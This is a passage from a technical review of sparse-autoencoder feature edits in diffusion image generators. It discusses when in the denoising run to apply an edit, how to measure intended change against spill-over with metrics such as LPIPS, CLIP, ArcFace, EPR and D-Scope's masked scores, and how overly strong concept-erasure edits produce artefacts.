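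The style criterion is lenient, since a change unrelated to the concept might increase the similarity about half the time. Edits that barely alter the style could therefore produce the final stage's 78%, so the average gain in similarity is more informative. This gain is about three times as large in the middle stage as in either of the others, at nearly the same strengths (8 in the early stage and 10 in the other two). The early style edits also changed the picture most and were the least successful.

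The layout comparison is harder to interpret because the edit strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. A stronger edit might have moved objects in the middle stage too, although the distortions at 400 make that doubtful. The middle stage's 35% may also include cases like the tea cup, where a new object in the target quadrant shifts the centre of mass even though the original object has not moved.

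### Each stage is 10 to 20 steps long

The success figures that the full paper labels $t = 1$, 0.5 and 0 come from edits over windows of steps, not single steps. In the workshop version, Tinaz and colleagues say they applied the layout edit for the first 40% of the run, or about 20 of the 50 steps. They used the SAE trained at $t = 1$ throughout this window and found that it also worked at nearby times. The middle window ran from $t = 0.6$ to 0.3 in the workshop version and from 0.6 to 0.2, or about 20 steps, in the full paper. The final stage covers about the last 10 steps.

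The early layout edit and the early and middle style edits have the same strengths in both versions, so the success figures very likely come from windows as well. If so, the times in the table's labels refer to the SAE used.

The 80% success rate is therefore for an edit applied about 20 times in a row, and a single edit at the same strength would presumably have less effect. We can learn more about one-step edits from the failures. If 20 consecutive edits in the middle stage can't move a dog, one edit there probably can't either, unless it's much stronger.

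Editing a single step could still be enough if the attribute is determined within a short part of the denoising run. *Critical windows* (2024) starts from the observation that certain features of the final image are determined within such narrow intervals, and develops a mathematical theory of this. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* describes an extension to features at several spatial scales, where the windows for large-scale features come first. A one-step edit inside such a window could have a much larger effect than the same edit elsewhere, so a sweep that tries only a few steps might miss the useful ones.

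### Shorter windows in Stable Diffusion XL

Surkov and colleagues tried shorter windows in the SDXL base model, using the SAEs they had trained on one-step SDXL Turbo. In one set of tests on a 25-step run, the edit began at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continued to the end. In the other, it covered only five steps (0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20 or 20–25). Step 0 is the start of the run, when the image is pure noise. In one example, they added a tiger-texture feature across a pirate's face and across a cat except for its ears.

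Editing at every step changed the original picture a lot, and starting later preserved more of it. This comparison mixes the effect of timing with that of the number of edits, since an edit that starts at step 20 is applied a fifth as many times as one that starts at step 0. The five-step windows all have the same number of edits, and they show that the best time to edit depends on the block. Features in up.0.1, which mostly affects colour and texture, start working later than features in down.2.1, which affects composition. Tinaz and colleagues found the same order in a different model with different SAEs.

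The results are example pictures, without success rates. Even the shortest window covers a fifth of the run, so these aren't one-step edits either.

Surkov and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the SAE's codes at consecutive steps. The codes change quickly at first, then remain very similar from one step to the next for most of the run. In the stable part, a feature active at one step will probably be active at the next, and moving an edit by one step may make little difference, though the exact step matters more at the start.

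Small changes can still add up over many steps. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so five such changes in the same direction would add up to about 90 degrees. Because the codes contain no negative values, two codes at that angle have no active features in common. High overlap between neighbouring steps therefore makes the next step worth trying, but it doesn't show that a feature found at step 5 is still relevant at step 20. Even when a feature stays active, adding it may have a different effect at each step.

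### Why one-step SDXL Turbo is a special case

When SDXL Turbo runs in one step, there is no choice of denoising step. An edit at that single step could be called early, because the step starts from pure noise, or late, because it produces the finished picture.

Surkov and colleagues point out that composition also comes before material and style in SDXL Turbo, but the progression happens across blocks instead of denoising steps. When they selected features for nine kinds of edit, the ones for colour, material, background and style came mostly from up.0.1, and those for the other edits mostly from up.0.0. For this model, choosing a block is therefore the closest equivalent of choosing a step.

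You can't infer from a successful edit in the one-step setting when to add the feature in a longer run. The four-step setting would be good for testing this, because it has only 15 possible combinations of steps to edit, and you could try all of them with the same feature and strength.

### Separating what a step adds from what it inherits

A feature that is active at some step may describe something that entered the picture much earlier. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, try to find out when each change enters. They record the update of the bottleneck's cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six times during a 50-step run. For each grid position and each pair of neighbouring times, they fit a linear prediction of the later activation from the earlier one and keep only the part that the prediction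 misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the normalised activation at the $i$-th recorded time, and $r_i$ is the residual. The SAE receives the first activation and the five residuals together, as one vector of 7,680 numbers, and describes this vector with an average of 50 active features out of 3,840. Each feature therefore covers the whole run. Apart from some rescaling, its direction at each time is

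$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the part of the feature's decoder column for time $i$. Suppose only $u_2$ is non-zero. The feature is then absent at times 0 and 1, enters at time 2 with direction $u_2$, and continues at time 3 with direction $W_3 u_2$. An ordinary SAE trained on the raw activations would have to store each of those later directions separately.

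The linear prediction explains 67% of the variance at the five later times, and copying the previous activation explains 57%. With the predictable part removed, 64% of the features have at least three-fifths of their effect, measured by squared size, at a single transition between neighbouring times, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. The contrast depends partly on the measure, since plain differences between neighbouring times give 59% and 37%.

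To test whether the features show when a change happened, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through the run, for example from a cat to a tiger, using 290 pairs of prompts and four possible switching times. They took the five features whose values changed most and estimated the switching time from when those features have their effect. The estimate was correct 60% of the time, compared with 25% (chance level) for the SAE trained on raw activations.

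The test also tells us something about when to edit. Switching the prompt later changed the picture much less:

| Step at which the prompt switched | Change in the edited region (90th percentile of LPIPS) |
|---|---|
| 9 of 50 | 0.63 |
| 19 of 50 | 0.40 |
| 29 of 50 | 0.15 |
| 39 of 50 | 0.04 |

Switching the prompt affects every step from then on, so it is an edit over a long window of steps. If replacing the whole prompt for the last 11 steps changes so little, adding one feature at step 39 alone is unlikely to replace an object, although it may still change fine texture.

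*Concept Insertion Success over Time in Diffusion Models through Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* measures the probability that a concept inserted at a given timestep appears in the final image. The timesteps at which insertion works differ between models and concepts. Measuring this probability doesn't require an SAE, so it is an easy way to rule out steps that are too late for the concept you want.

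Yeung and colleagues also tested steering, but at every denoising step, so this was another window edit. They moved each picture towards a target prompt and compared methods by how much CLIP similarity to that prompt increased for the same change in LPIPS. At an LPIPS of 0.25, similarity increased by 0.337 with the new SAE, 0.204 with a single dictionary shared across times, and 0.319 with a method that uses no SAE. The difference between the new SAE and the shared dictionary is statistically clear at this LPIPS, but most of the other differences are within the uncertainty. The steering direction also combined all the features that differed between the two prompts, so the test doesn't measure how well one feature works.

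The network recomputes its bottleneck activations from the noisy image at each denoising step, so an edit to them persists only to the extent that it changes that image. The linear predictions work because neighbouring steps receive nearly the same image, so they don't guarantee that a feature added once, at the transition where it enters, will persist through the rest of the run. You could still use the prediction as a test. If the later activations in the edited run follow $W_{i+1}\phi_i$, the edit has probably produced the same kind of change that the feature normally accompanies.

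### One step or a window

A window edit repeats the push, so a one-step edit needs to be stronger to have the same effect. The DDIM rule gives a rough idea of how much stronger. Suppose the edit shifts the noise prediction by the same $\delta$ at every edited step, and the rest of the run treats the resulting change as picture content. One edited step then shifts the finished picture by

$$(r_{t-1} - r_t)\,\delta, \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}$$

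where $r_t$ is now the ratio of noise to picture at time $t$. When you add up these shifts over a window from $a$ down to $b$, the terms in between cancel, and the total is $(r_b - r_a)\,\delta$. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and 50 steps, we can compare single steps with a 20-step window from $t = 600$ to $t = 200$:

| Single edited step | Share of the window's effect | Strength needed to match the window |
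|---|---|---|
| 600 to 580 | 13% | 8 times |
| 500 to 480 | 6.5% | 15 times |
| 400 to 380 | 3.6% | 28 times |
| 220 to 200 | 1.6% | 61 times |

The first step of the window has about eight times as much effect as the last, so a one-step edit should usually come early in the stage that suits the attribute. Stable Diffusion uses a different noise schedule, so its exact figures will differ. The calculation also leaves out how the network responds. The network may remove an early edit as noise or amplify one that crosses a boundary, and the same feature direction may shift the noise prediction by different amounts at different steps.

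At these multiples, a one-step edit may push the activations far outside their usual range. A window edit has a different weakness, which is that it keeps pushing after the model has adapted the rest of the picture to the change. After a one-step edit, all the remaining steps can fit the change into the picture, but they may also undo it or spread it further.

There is little evidence on which of these matters more. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a paper on visualising features, compares steering at every step with steering only at the steps where a feature is normally active. The differences were subtle, but steering at fewer steps made pictures less washed out and objects more recognisable, and in one case it kept the picture from collapsing into a static colour. For some features the two schedules were nearly identical because the feature was active throughout the run. The results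 suggest that steering at extra steps can do harm, but the shorter schedule could still include many steps.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) finds that steering helps most during the early, high-noise steps. The method improves video quality by adjusting unusually large activations. It doesn't use SAE features, so the result is weak evidence about when to edit a feature to add a smile.

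The best evidence from true one-step edits is still the work of Park and colleagues, who found that a single push changed different kinds of attributes depending on the step. Their directions came from the Jacobian at each step, so the direction changed along with the timing. For SAE features, there seems to be no published test that does any of the following:

- add the same feature vector at each step in turn, with everything else fixed
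- compare a one-step edit with a window edit that changes the target attribute by the same amount, and measure the spill-over of each
- repeat the stage experiments of Tinaz and colleagues with one dictionary and the same relative strength in every stage
- compare features with random directions of the same length at each step.

We therefore don't know whether one-step edits cause less unintended change than edits across a window of steps. One-step edits alter fewer activations directly, but their effects may not be more local if they need 15 times the strength.

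### How to sweep the step

A sweep takes one feature and tries it at different steps, keeping everything else the same. For a 50-step run, you could do it like this:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the sampler, the number of steps, the guidance strength and about 20 combinations of prompt and starting noise. Run each one without an edit and save the noisy image at every step. A result from DDIM may not apply to a sampler that adds fresh noise, because fresh noise can keep an attribute undecided for longer.
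2. **Use one vector.** Take the feature direction from a single dictionary that covers the whole run, as in *SharedSAE*.
3. **Set the strength relative to each step.** Activations can be much larger at some steps than at others. *D-Scope* (2026), which steers single features in diffusion transformers at every step, handles this by measuring the typical length of the activation vectors at each step in unedited runs. It then multiplies this length by a constant. You can do the same for a one-step edit, with perhaps three values of the constant.
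4. **Try every fifth step.** Edit at step 1, then in a separate run at step 6, and so on up to step 46. With ten positions, three strengths and 20 starting points, you get 600 edited pictures. They cost about as much as 330 complete runs, because each run starts from the saved noisy image.
5. **Repeat with a random direction.** Give it the same length and positions as the feature. If the random direction has the most effect at the same steps, you may have found steps where the model is sensitive to any push, whatever the feature.
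6. **Score the target and the spill-over separately.** Plot the gain in the target attribute against the change in the rest of the picture, with one curve per step. Comparing steps at the same strength alone would favour those where the sampler lets more of the edit through. Comparing them at the same amount of spill-over tells you which step gives the most useful change.
7. **Fill in the gaps.** Test every step between the best position and its neighbours on both sides. If the effect rises and falls sharply, the attribute may have a narrow critical window, and you should also check the gaps next to any other promising position.
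8. **Compare with a window.** Apply the same feature to the five steps around the best one, and lower the strength until the target attribute changes by the same amount as in the one-step edit. Then compare the spill-over.
9. **Confirm the choice on new pictures.** The best of ten steps will look better than it really is on the pictures you used to choose it. Run the chosen step, its two neighbours and the random direction again, with new prompts and new starting noise.

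## Measuring how far the change spreads in the image

Comparing two edits takes at least two measurements, one of the intended change and one of any other changes. Some measures show where the image changed, and others show what changed.

### Pixel differences inside and outside a region

The most direct measure compares the edited and unedited pictures pixel by pixel. For pixel $p$, add up the differences in the three colour channels:

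$$d_p = \sum_{c} \lvert x'_{p,c} - x_{p,c} \rvert$$

Each channel runs from 0 to 255, so $d_p$ can be at most 765. You then average $d_p$ over the region you meant to change, and separately over the rest of the image.

In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, an earlier version of *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) measured the spread without drawing a mask. They took pictures in which a feature was highly active, strengthened or weakened it in proportion to its own value, and used its activation map to define the region. A patch counted as inside if the feature was more active there than in half of the picture's patches, and as outside if the feature was not active there. They left out the patches in between.

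| Block | Inside, strength 5 | Outside, strength 5 | Ratio | Inside, strength 10 | Outside, strength 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 101.4 | 78.7 | 1.3 | 128.9 | 105.6 | 1.2 |
| mid.0 | 33.2 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 59.9 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| up.0.0 | 63.6 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 88.6 | 37.1 | 2.4 |
| up.0.1 | 68.6 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 98.9 | 34.7 | 2.8 |

The paper's caption lists the two numbers in the opposite order, but only the order used here fits the paper's conclusion that up-path features act mostly inside the areas where they are active.

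The outside change is smallest for mid.0, but only because its features do little anywhere. Relative to the inside change, up.0.1 is the most contained block and down.2.1 the least, so the two up-path blocks are good places to start for a local edit in SDXL Turbo. Doubling the strength raised the outside change by a larger factor than the inside change in all four blocks, so a feature that looks contained in a weak edit may be less so in a strong one. This didn't always hold for edits that weakened features. In up.0.1, the ratio of inside to outside change rose from 4.5 at strength −5 to 4.7 at −10.

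These averages don't account for the area of each region. If the active region covers a tenth of the picture and the rest counts as outside, an up.0.1 feature at strength 5 contributes 0.1 × 68.6 = 6.9 to the picture's average change from inside the region and 0.9 × 21.9 = 19.7 from outside. About three-quarters of the total change is then outside the region, even though the average pixel inside changes three times as much as the average pixel outside.

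A faint change everywhere and a large change in one place can also have the same average. Brightening the whole background by seven levels per channel gives a difference of 21 per pixel, which few people would notice. Turning 3% of the background from black to white gives about the same average. The median is 21 in the first case and zero in the second. Surkov and colleagues' $k = 20$ reconstruction of down.2.1 changed pixels by 56 on average, but the median was only 29, so some pixels changed far more than most.

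### Does the mask or the feature keep the change local?

Multiplying a feature by a factor changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so the activation map acted as a mask in these tests. The figures for the area outside the mask therefore measure how far the change spread from where the edit was applied. They don't show whether the effect of an up.0.1 feature would stay in one place if you added the feature everywhere.

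Surkov and colleagues turned features on at every position in unrelated images and concluded that this doesn't suit the up.0.1 block, whose features usually act locally. They got much better results with hand-painted masks, which let them change one texture after another and leave the rest of the image alone.

It therefore matters how you apply the feature:

| How you add the feature | What a small outside change tells you |
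|---|---|
| Inside a mask you drew | The change did not travel far from the mask |
| In proportion to its own activation | The change did not travel far from where the feature was already active |
| By the same amount everywhere | The rest of the network responds to the feature only in certain places |

Only the last test can show that the change is local because of how the feature affects the network. A feature for ears might pass it if the later blocks draw ears only where there is a head. A feature for tiger texture would probably fail, although it may be more useful than the ear feature when applied with a mask.

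The pixel differences also come from one-step SDXL Turbo, where no later step can spread the change further. An edit at one early step of a 50-step run may well be less contained than these ratios suggest.

### LPIPS, CLIP similarity and ArcFace

Pixel differences exaggerate small movements. If a striped shirt shifts by half a stripe, nearly every pixel in it changes, but most people would call it the same shirt. LPIPS reduces this problem by comparing the activations that the two pictures produce in a network trained to recognise objects:

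$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{p} \big\lVert w_l \odot (y_{l,p} - y'_{l,p}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $y_{l,p}$ is the normalised activation vector at layer $l$ and position $p$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ come from training the score to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

LPIPS doesn't measure whether a change is right or wrong, so a smile and a scar can raise it equally, and an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. The usual version also averages over the whole picture. To measure spill-over, *D-Scope* keeps the value at each position, widens the mask by 12 pixels, and averages only the values outside it.

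That margin may be too small. Each activation in AlexNet, the recognition network used here, depends on a patch of the picture, and in the deepest layer that patch is roughly 160 pixels wide. A change inside the mask can therefore raise the score well outside it. You can check for this by pasting the unedited pixels back inside the mask and computing LPIPS again. Any remaining difference comes from outside the mask, though the paste may leave a visible seam if the surroundings changed.

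CLIP similarity is more useful for measuring the target. CLIP turns the picture and a phrase such as "smiling face" into vectors, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. Subtracting the unedited picture's score gives the gain from the edit. A score for the whole picture doesn't show where the gain came from, so a red wall could raise the score for "red dress". *D-Scope* reduces this problem by cropping the picture to a box around the target object before scoring it with SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

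For portraits, researchers often also use ArcFace, a face recognition network. It finds and aligns the face in each picture and turns it into a vector of 512 numbers. The cosine between the two vectors is high if the faces look like the same person. Because ArcFace works on the aligned face, it is little use for detecting changes to the background or clothes. It also needs a face in both pictures, so *CASL* follows the common practice of leaving out pairs in which the software detects no face. This can remove an edit's worst failures from the average, so the number of excluded pairs should appear next to the score.

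### Controls for an image measurement

The edited and unedited pictures have to come from the same starting noise, which is easy to arrange for generated pictures. With a real photograph, you first have to find noise from which the model can reproduce it, and the reproduction isn't exact. In *CASL*, reproducing portraits this way without any edit gave an average LPIPS of 0.169 and an ArcFace similarity of 0.943. It is better to compare the edited picture with the unedited reproduction than with the photograph, because comparing it with the photograph would attribute these reproduction errors to the edit.

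If the edit puts the SAE's decoded code back into the model, you also need a control run that decodes the code with every feature at its original value. When Surkov and colleagues did this with $k = 10$ at mid.0, the average pixel changed by 44. Strengthening a mid.0 feature at strength 5 changed pixels inside its active area by less, 33. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different pictures, but it suggests that reconstruction error could easily hide the effect of a mid.0 feature. Edits that add only the difference don't need this control.

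Neither run tests whether the feature's direction matters. Testing that requires edits with random directions of the same length in the same mask. Several are needed because some random directions will have larger effects than others by chance. Even with 19 of them, a feature no better than a random direction would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest target score.

The random directions also show how much of the locality comes from the mask. If a smile feature changes the mouth 4 times as much as the rest of the face, and random directions in the same mask change it 3.8 times as much, the mask explains nearly all of the locality. But the network may barely respond to a random direction, as Haas and colleagues found at moderate strengths. A feature for something unrelated is then a useful second control, because the activations vary along its direction.

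When you compare two features, matching their effect on the target matters more than matching the length of the edits. One feature may cause less spill-over only because it changes the image less overall. You can vary the strength of each and compare them where the target has changed by the same amount, or compare target gains at the same LPIPS, as in the steering test by Yeung and colleagues. They also report 95% bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the prompt pairs or pictures and recalculating the average. These intervals are useful because, in a small set of pictures, one feature can easily appear to cause less spill-over than another by chance.

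### RIEBench moves groups of features

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench to test edits made inside the network. They adapted it from PIE-Bench, an editing benchmark that measures the edited region and the background separately. Each task has a prompt for the original picture and a prompt for the desired one, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes".

They generate both pictures and outline the animals with the segmentation model Grounded SAM2. They then average each feature's activity over the outlined area and the denoising steps, and rank the features by how much they distinguish the pig from the bunny. To make the edit, they run the bunny prompt again, adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

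The nine categories are changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing its content, pose, colour or material, the background, or the style. "Content" includes changes such as making a calm woman laugh. The procedure varies between them:

- To add flowers to a woman's hair, they use the outline of the flowers in both runs.
- To delete an object, they compare it with the rest of the same picture, subtract the object's features and add those of its surroundings.
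- To turn a black raven white, they average each feature over the white raven and apply that value across the black one, because the two outlines don't match. This loses the detail of where each feature was active.
- To change the style, they use the whole picture, so there is no region outside the edit.

For comparison, they transfer individual neurons in the same way as SAE features, and they try activation steering, which adds one dense direction. They vary the strength and the number of features or neurons, which is sensible because neither method has a single natural setting.

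Measuring only the target region can miss unwanted changes elsewhere when an object is deleted. When Surkov and colleagues removed a laptop from a table in front of a lion, it reappeared in another part of the picture, which they describe as a frequent failure. That edit would score well if only the masked area were measured. Measuring the surroundings would reveal a change, but identifying it as a laptop would require an object detector.

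RIEBench often transfers many features at once, so its results are not evidence about editing one feature. Surkov and colleagues conclude that they should have used fewer features and probably a lower strength in their example of a style edit, which turns a photograph of a clown into pixel art. But the tasks and masks would work just as well for editing a single feature at a single step.

### CASL and the Editing Precision Ratio

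An attribute classifier is a network trained to recognise one property, such as whether a person is smiling. With a set of classifiers, you can measure an edit's effect on many properties at once. *CASL* combines these measurements into one number, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR).

Let $f_j(x)$ be the classifier's score for attribute $j$ in picture $x$. For $N$ pairs of original and edited pictures, the average change in that attribute is

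$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lvert f_j(x'_i) - f_j(x_i) \big\rvert$$

The EPR divides the change in the target attribute by the average change in the $L$ other attributes:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{target}}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j \neq target} \Delta_j}$$

The scores are logits, the numbers that a classifier produces before converting them to probabilities. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so the probability of a smile can hardly rise for a face that is already smiling. For example, increasing the logit from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.97%.

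The face data have labels for 40 attributes, which leaves 39 besides the target. If an edit changes the smile score by 6 and each of the others by 1, the EPR is 6. If it also changes the score for "male" by 6, the average for the other attributes rises only to (38 × 1 + 6)/39 = 1.13, and the EPR falls to 5.3. An edit that changes a person's apparent sex can therefore still get a good EPR, so the largest unwanted change is worth reporting as well as the average.

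The formula has some other weaknesses:

- Because it uses absolute values, an edit that removes smiles scores as well as one that adds them.
- Some of the other attributes, such as raised cheekbones or a slightly open mouth, are part of smiling, and the ratio counts them as side effects.
- Anything without a label, such as the pattern of a wallpaper, has no effect on it.

*CASL* tests its edits on 32 randomly chosen celebrity portraits per attribute, using one SAE feature at a time. The baselines include SwiftEdit, which edits a picture from a text description in one step. These are the results for smiling:

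| Method | EPR | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.68 ± 0.29 | 0.126 | 0.169 | 0.943 |
| BoundaryDiffusion | 1.23 ± 0.98 | 0.166 | 0.251 | 0.564 |
| Asyrp | 3.20 ± 2.18 | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.238 |
| SwiftEdit | 3.36 ± 2.06 | 0.171 | 0.251 | 0.358 |
| *CASL* | 4.47 ± 2.32 | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.566 |

*CASL* and BoundaryDiffusion changed the pictures by almost the same amount according to LPIPS and ArcFace, but *CASL* got a much higher EPR, which measures of preservation alone would not show. Asyrp changed the person's identity much more than *CASL* did, even though the two matched on CLIP similarity. The CLIP scores also somewhat favour Asyrp and *CASL*, since both learn their edits with a CLIP-based objective.

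If the spreads are standard deviations over the 32 portraits, each average has a standard error of about 0.4, and *CASL*'s lead is a little over twice the standard error of the difference against Asyrp and about twice against SwiftEdit. That is moderate evidence that *CASL* does better on smiling. On the other four attributes, it leads the best baseline by between 0.03 and 0.13, which is well within the uncertainty. For a big nose, its EPR is 1.06, against 1.04 for Concept Sliders, which trains small changes to the model's weights.

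You also can't compare EPRs between attributes, because the attributes' logits have different scales. Reconstruction alone scores 0.68 for smiling but 0.11 for blond hair. *CASL* scores about 13 times as high as reconstruction for blond hair and about 7 times as high for smiling, even though its raw EPR is lower for blond hair (1.39) than for smiling (4.47).

*CASL* also varied the number of features. With a single feature, the EPR for smiling stayed nearly constant as the strength increased, which means that the side effects grew about as fast as the smile. With more features, the EPR fell as the strength increased, and at a fixed strength it fell steadily as the number of features grew. Adding features also makes the edit larger, but size alone doesn't explain the drop, since a stronger edit with one feature had about the same precision. These results support using one feature when one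 is enough.

However, these results tell us little about SAE feature directions, because *CASL* doesn't add the decoder column. It trains a separate linear mapping from the SAE's code to a shift in the activations. With one feature $i$, the change at position $p$ is

$$\Delta h_p = \alpha\, s_{p,i}\, m_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength, $s_{p,i}$ is the feature's value and $m_i$ is a column of the trained mapping. The training objective rewards shifts that make the picture look more like "smiling face" to CLIP, much as in Asyrp. The SAE supplies only the feature's value at each position. On its own, the top feature for smiling separates smiling from unsmiling faces with an accuracy of just 67%, where guessing gives 50%, so much of the edit's precision probably comes from the mapping. Replacing $m_i$ with a decoder column of the same length would test this.

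It is also unclear how many steps *CASL* edits. The main text describes injecting a shift once during sampling, but the supplement describes adding it at every step from $t = 999$ to $t = 500$, about 50 times, and explicitly states that the edit isn't confined to one step. The results are therefore best read as those of a window edit.

*CASL* checks the EPR against ratings from ten people, who judged how well edited pictures matched the description and how well they preserved the person's identity. The ratings largely followed the same trends as the EPR. With so few raters, this agreement supports using the EPR for rough comparisons between methods, but not for settling small differences.

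### D-Scope on diffusion transformers

*D-Scope* comes closest to measuring what one SAE feature does inside a mask. Its benchmark has 100 target descriptions, such as "red dress" or "open umbrella", each with ten starting prompts. Half of the prompts don't specify the attribute, and the other half contradict it, for example by asking for a green dress when the target is a red one. SAM 3 outlines the object in the unedited picture, and the edit adds one decoder direction at every position inside the outline.

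To find the feature, *D-Scope* collects the 64 image patches that activate each feature most, averages their SigLIP 2 vectors and picks the feature whose average is closest to the description. This direct search sometimes finds a feature for dresses when the user wanted red. A contrastive search first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress", so the match depends more on the colour.

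The paper tests 15 SAEs on each of two generators that can make a picture in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. It also reuses the SANA-Sprint SAEs, without retraining, on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. The edit applies at every denoising step, so in SANA it is a window edit over the whole run. The table compares the contrastive search, using one type of SAE, with two references that have access to the desired picture's prompt. The first adds a dense direction, the difference between the average activations of the desired and original objects, inside the same mask. The second generates a new picture from the new prompt and the same noise.

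| Generator | Edit | Gain in the target region | LPIPS outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | One SAE feature | 0.033 | 0.166 |
| | Dense direction | 0.039 | 0.147 |
| | New prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | One SAE feature | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| | Dense direction | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| | New prompt | 0.036 | 0.290 |
| SANA | One SAE feature | 0.030 | 0.242 |
| | Dense direction | 0.035 | 0.219 |
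| | New prompt | 0.039 | 0.421 |

The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the cropped object and the description. Editing one feature achieved most of the gain of the dense direction, even though *D-Scope* chose that feature from the text alone. Colours and textures were easier to change than states such as an open umbrella.

However, using one feature didn't make the edit more local in the image, even though the edit is sparse in the SAE's code. In both SANA models, all 15 SAEs with the contrastive search changed the surroundings more than the dense direction did and achieved less in the target region. In Nitro-1-PixArt, they changed the surroundings slightly less but again achieved less in the target region.

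The slower SANA model also had more spill-over than SANA-Sprint. For one of the TopK SAEs, LPIPS outside the mask rose from 0.157 on SANA-Sprint to 0.235 on SANA, while the gain fell slightly. Repeating the edit over more steps could explain this, although the two models also differ in other ways. The increase was about the same for the dense direction, so it isn't specific to SAE features.

For each picture, *D-Scope* tried ten strengths, kept the one with the largest gain in the target region, and measured LPIPS outside the mask on that same picture. This selection affects both columns of the table.

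The gains are probably too high because each one is the best result from ten strengths. If an edit changed the similarity only at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten independent attempts would still show an average gain of about 0.015. The real bias should be smaller because pictures made at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, but a positive gain isn't enough to show that a feature works. The right baseline would be a random direction with the same choice of ten strengths. The steering benchmark doesn't include one, but the comparison between the two searches partly makes up for this. In SANA-Sprint, the average gain was 0.031 for contrastive search and 0.022 for direct search. Both used the same mask and the same ten strengths, so the choice of feature matters.

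The spill-over may also be too high, because it affects which strength is selected only when two strengths tie. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the mask, so someone making a real edit would stop at 0.15. It would be more useful in practice to choose the strength on one set of pictures and report both scores on another.

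The mask can also mislead because it follows the object in the unedited picture. When a closed umbrella opens, for example, most of the new umbrella lies outside the mask and counts as spill-over. For edits that change an object's shape, you could use a mask that covers the object both before and after the edit. But if the edit makes an object grow when it shouldn't, this mask won't count the growth as spill-over.

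A separate experiment in *D-Scope* has a better control. The experiment suppresses one of ten artistic styles by multiplying a single feature by a negative number wherever that feature exceeds a threshold. A classifier then checks whether the picture still has the style. Among SAEs that preserved other styles and objects at least 90% of the time, the best one removed the style from 53.8% of SANA-Sprint pictures and 44.0% of Nitro-1-PixArt pictures. The control, which used the feature, threshold and multiplier for a different style, removed it from only 3.5% and 1.2%.

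Those low figures match the classifier's error rates on the unedited pictures, so the mismatched edits had no measurable effect on the target style. They may have hardly changed anything, because a watercolour feature is probably below its threshold over most of a mosaic, and the edit does nothing there. The control does show that the suppression depends on choosing the right feature. You could test whether the direction itself matters by adding the watercolour direction to the mosaic at the same positions and with the same length as the mosaic edit.

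## How the edits fail or spill over

An SAE edit can ruin the picture, leave the target unchanged, or change something it shouldn't. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from concept erasure, where researchers try to stop a model from drawing something, such as horses, without affecting anything else. The usual test is UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. A classifier checks how often the target disappears and how often other objects and styles remain.

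### Edits that are too strong

After a very strong edit, the picture may show a grey blob where the horse should be, a ghostly outline, or little except flat colour. Cassano and colleagues link these artefacts to out-of-distribution activations. They tested four pipelines: SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE in Stable Diffusion v1.5, and Surkov and colleagues' SAE in SDXL Turbo. SAEmnesia and G-SAE use labels during training to tie features to named concepts.

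For each object, they generated one picture with the edit and one without, and compared the activations at the positions where the SAE detected the object. They then counted artefacts in a larger set of pictures. Among unedited pictures, 2% from Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo had artefacts.

| Pipeline | Values outside the normal range | Norms outside the normal range | Pictures with artefacts | Artefacts with patch replacement |
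|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

The first two columns show results at each pipeline's median strength. G-SAE gave nearly every activation vector an unusual norm, but it had the fewest unusual individual values and the fewest artefacts. The norm alone may therefore be a poor warning sign of artefacts, although four pipelines are too few to be sure.

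These edits can easily change a feature by more than is needed to turn it off. SAeUron and SAEmnesia change a feature's value from $s$ to $\gamma \mu s$, where $\gamma$ is a negative multiplier and $\mu$ is the feature's average value on pictures of the concept. Suppose $\mu = 2$, $s = 3$ and $\gamma = -10$. The new value is −60, so the edit moves the activation by 63 along the feature direction, although a move of 3 would have turned the feature off.

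Some of the damage might instead come from losing the reconstruction error. Cassano and colleagues describe SAeUron as replacing the activation with the decoder's output, which deletes that error. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, describe the same procedure as keeping it. Because these descriptions conflict, anyone reusing the method would need to check its implementation.

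### Using the SAE only to find the object

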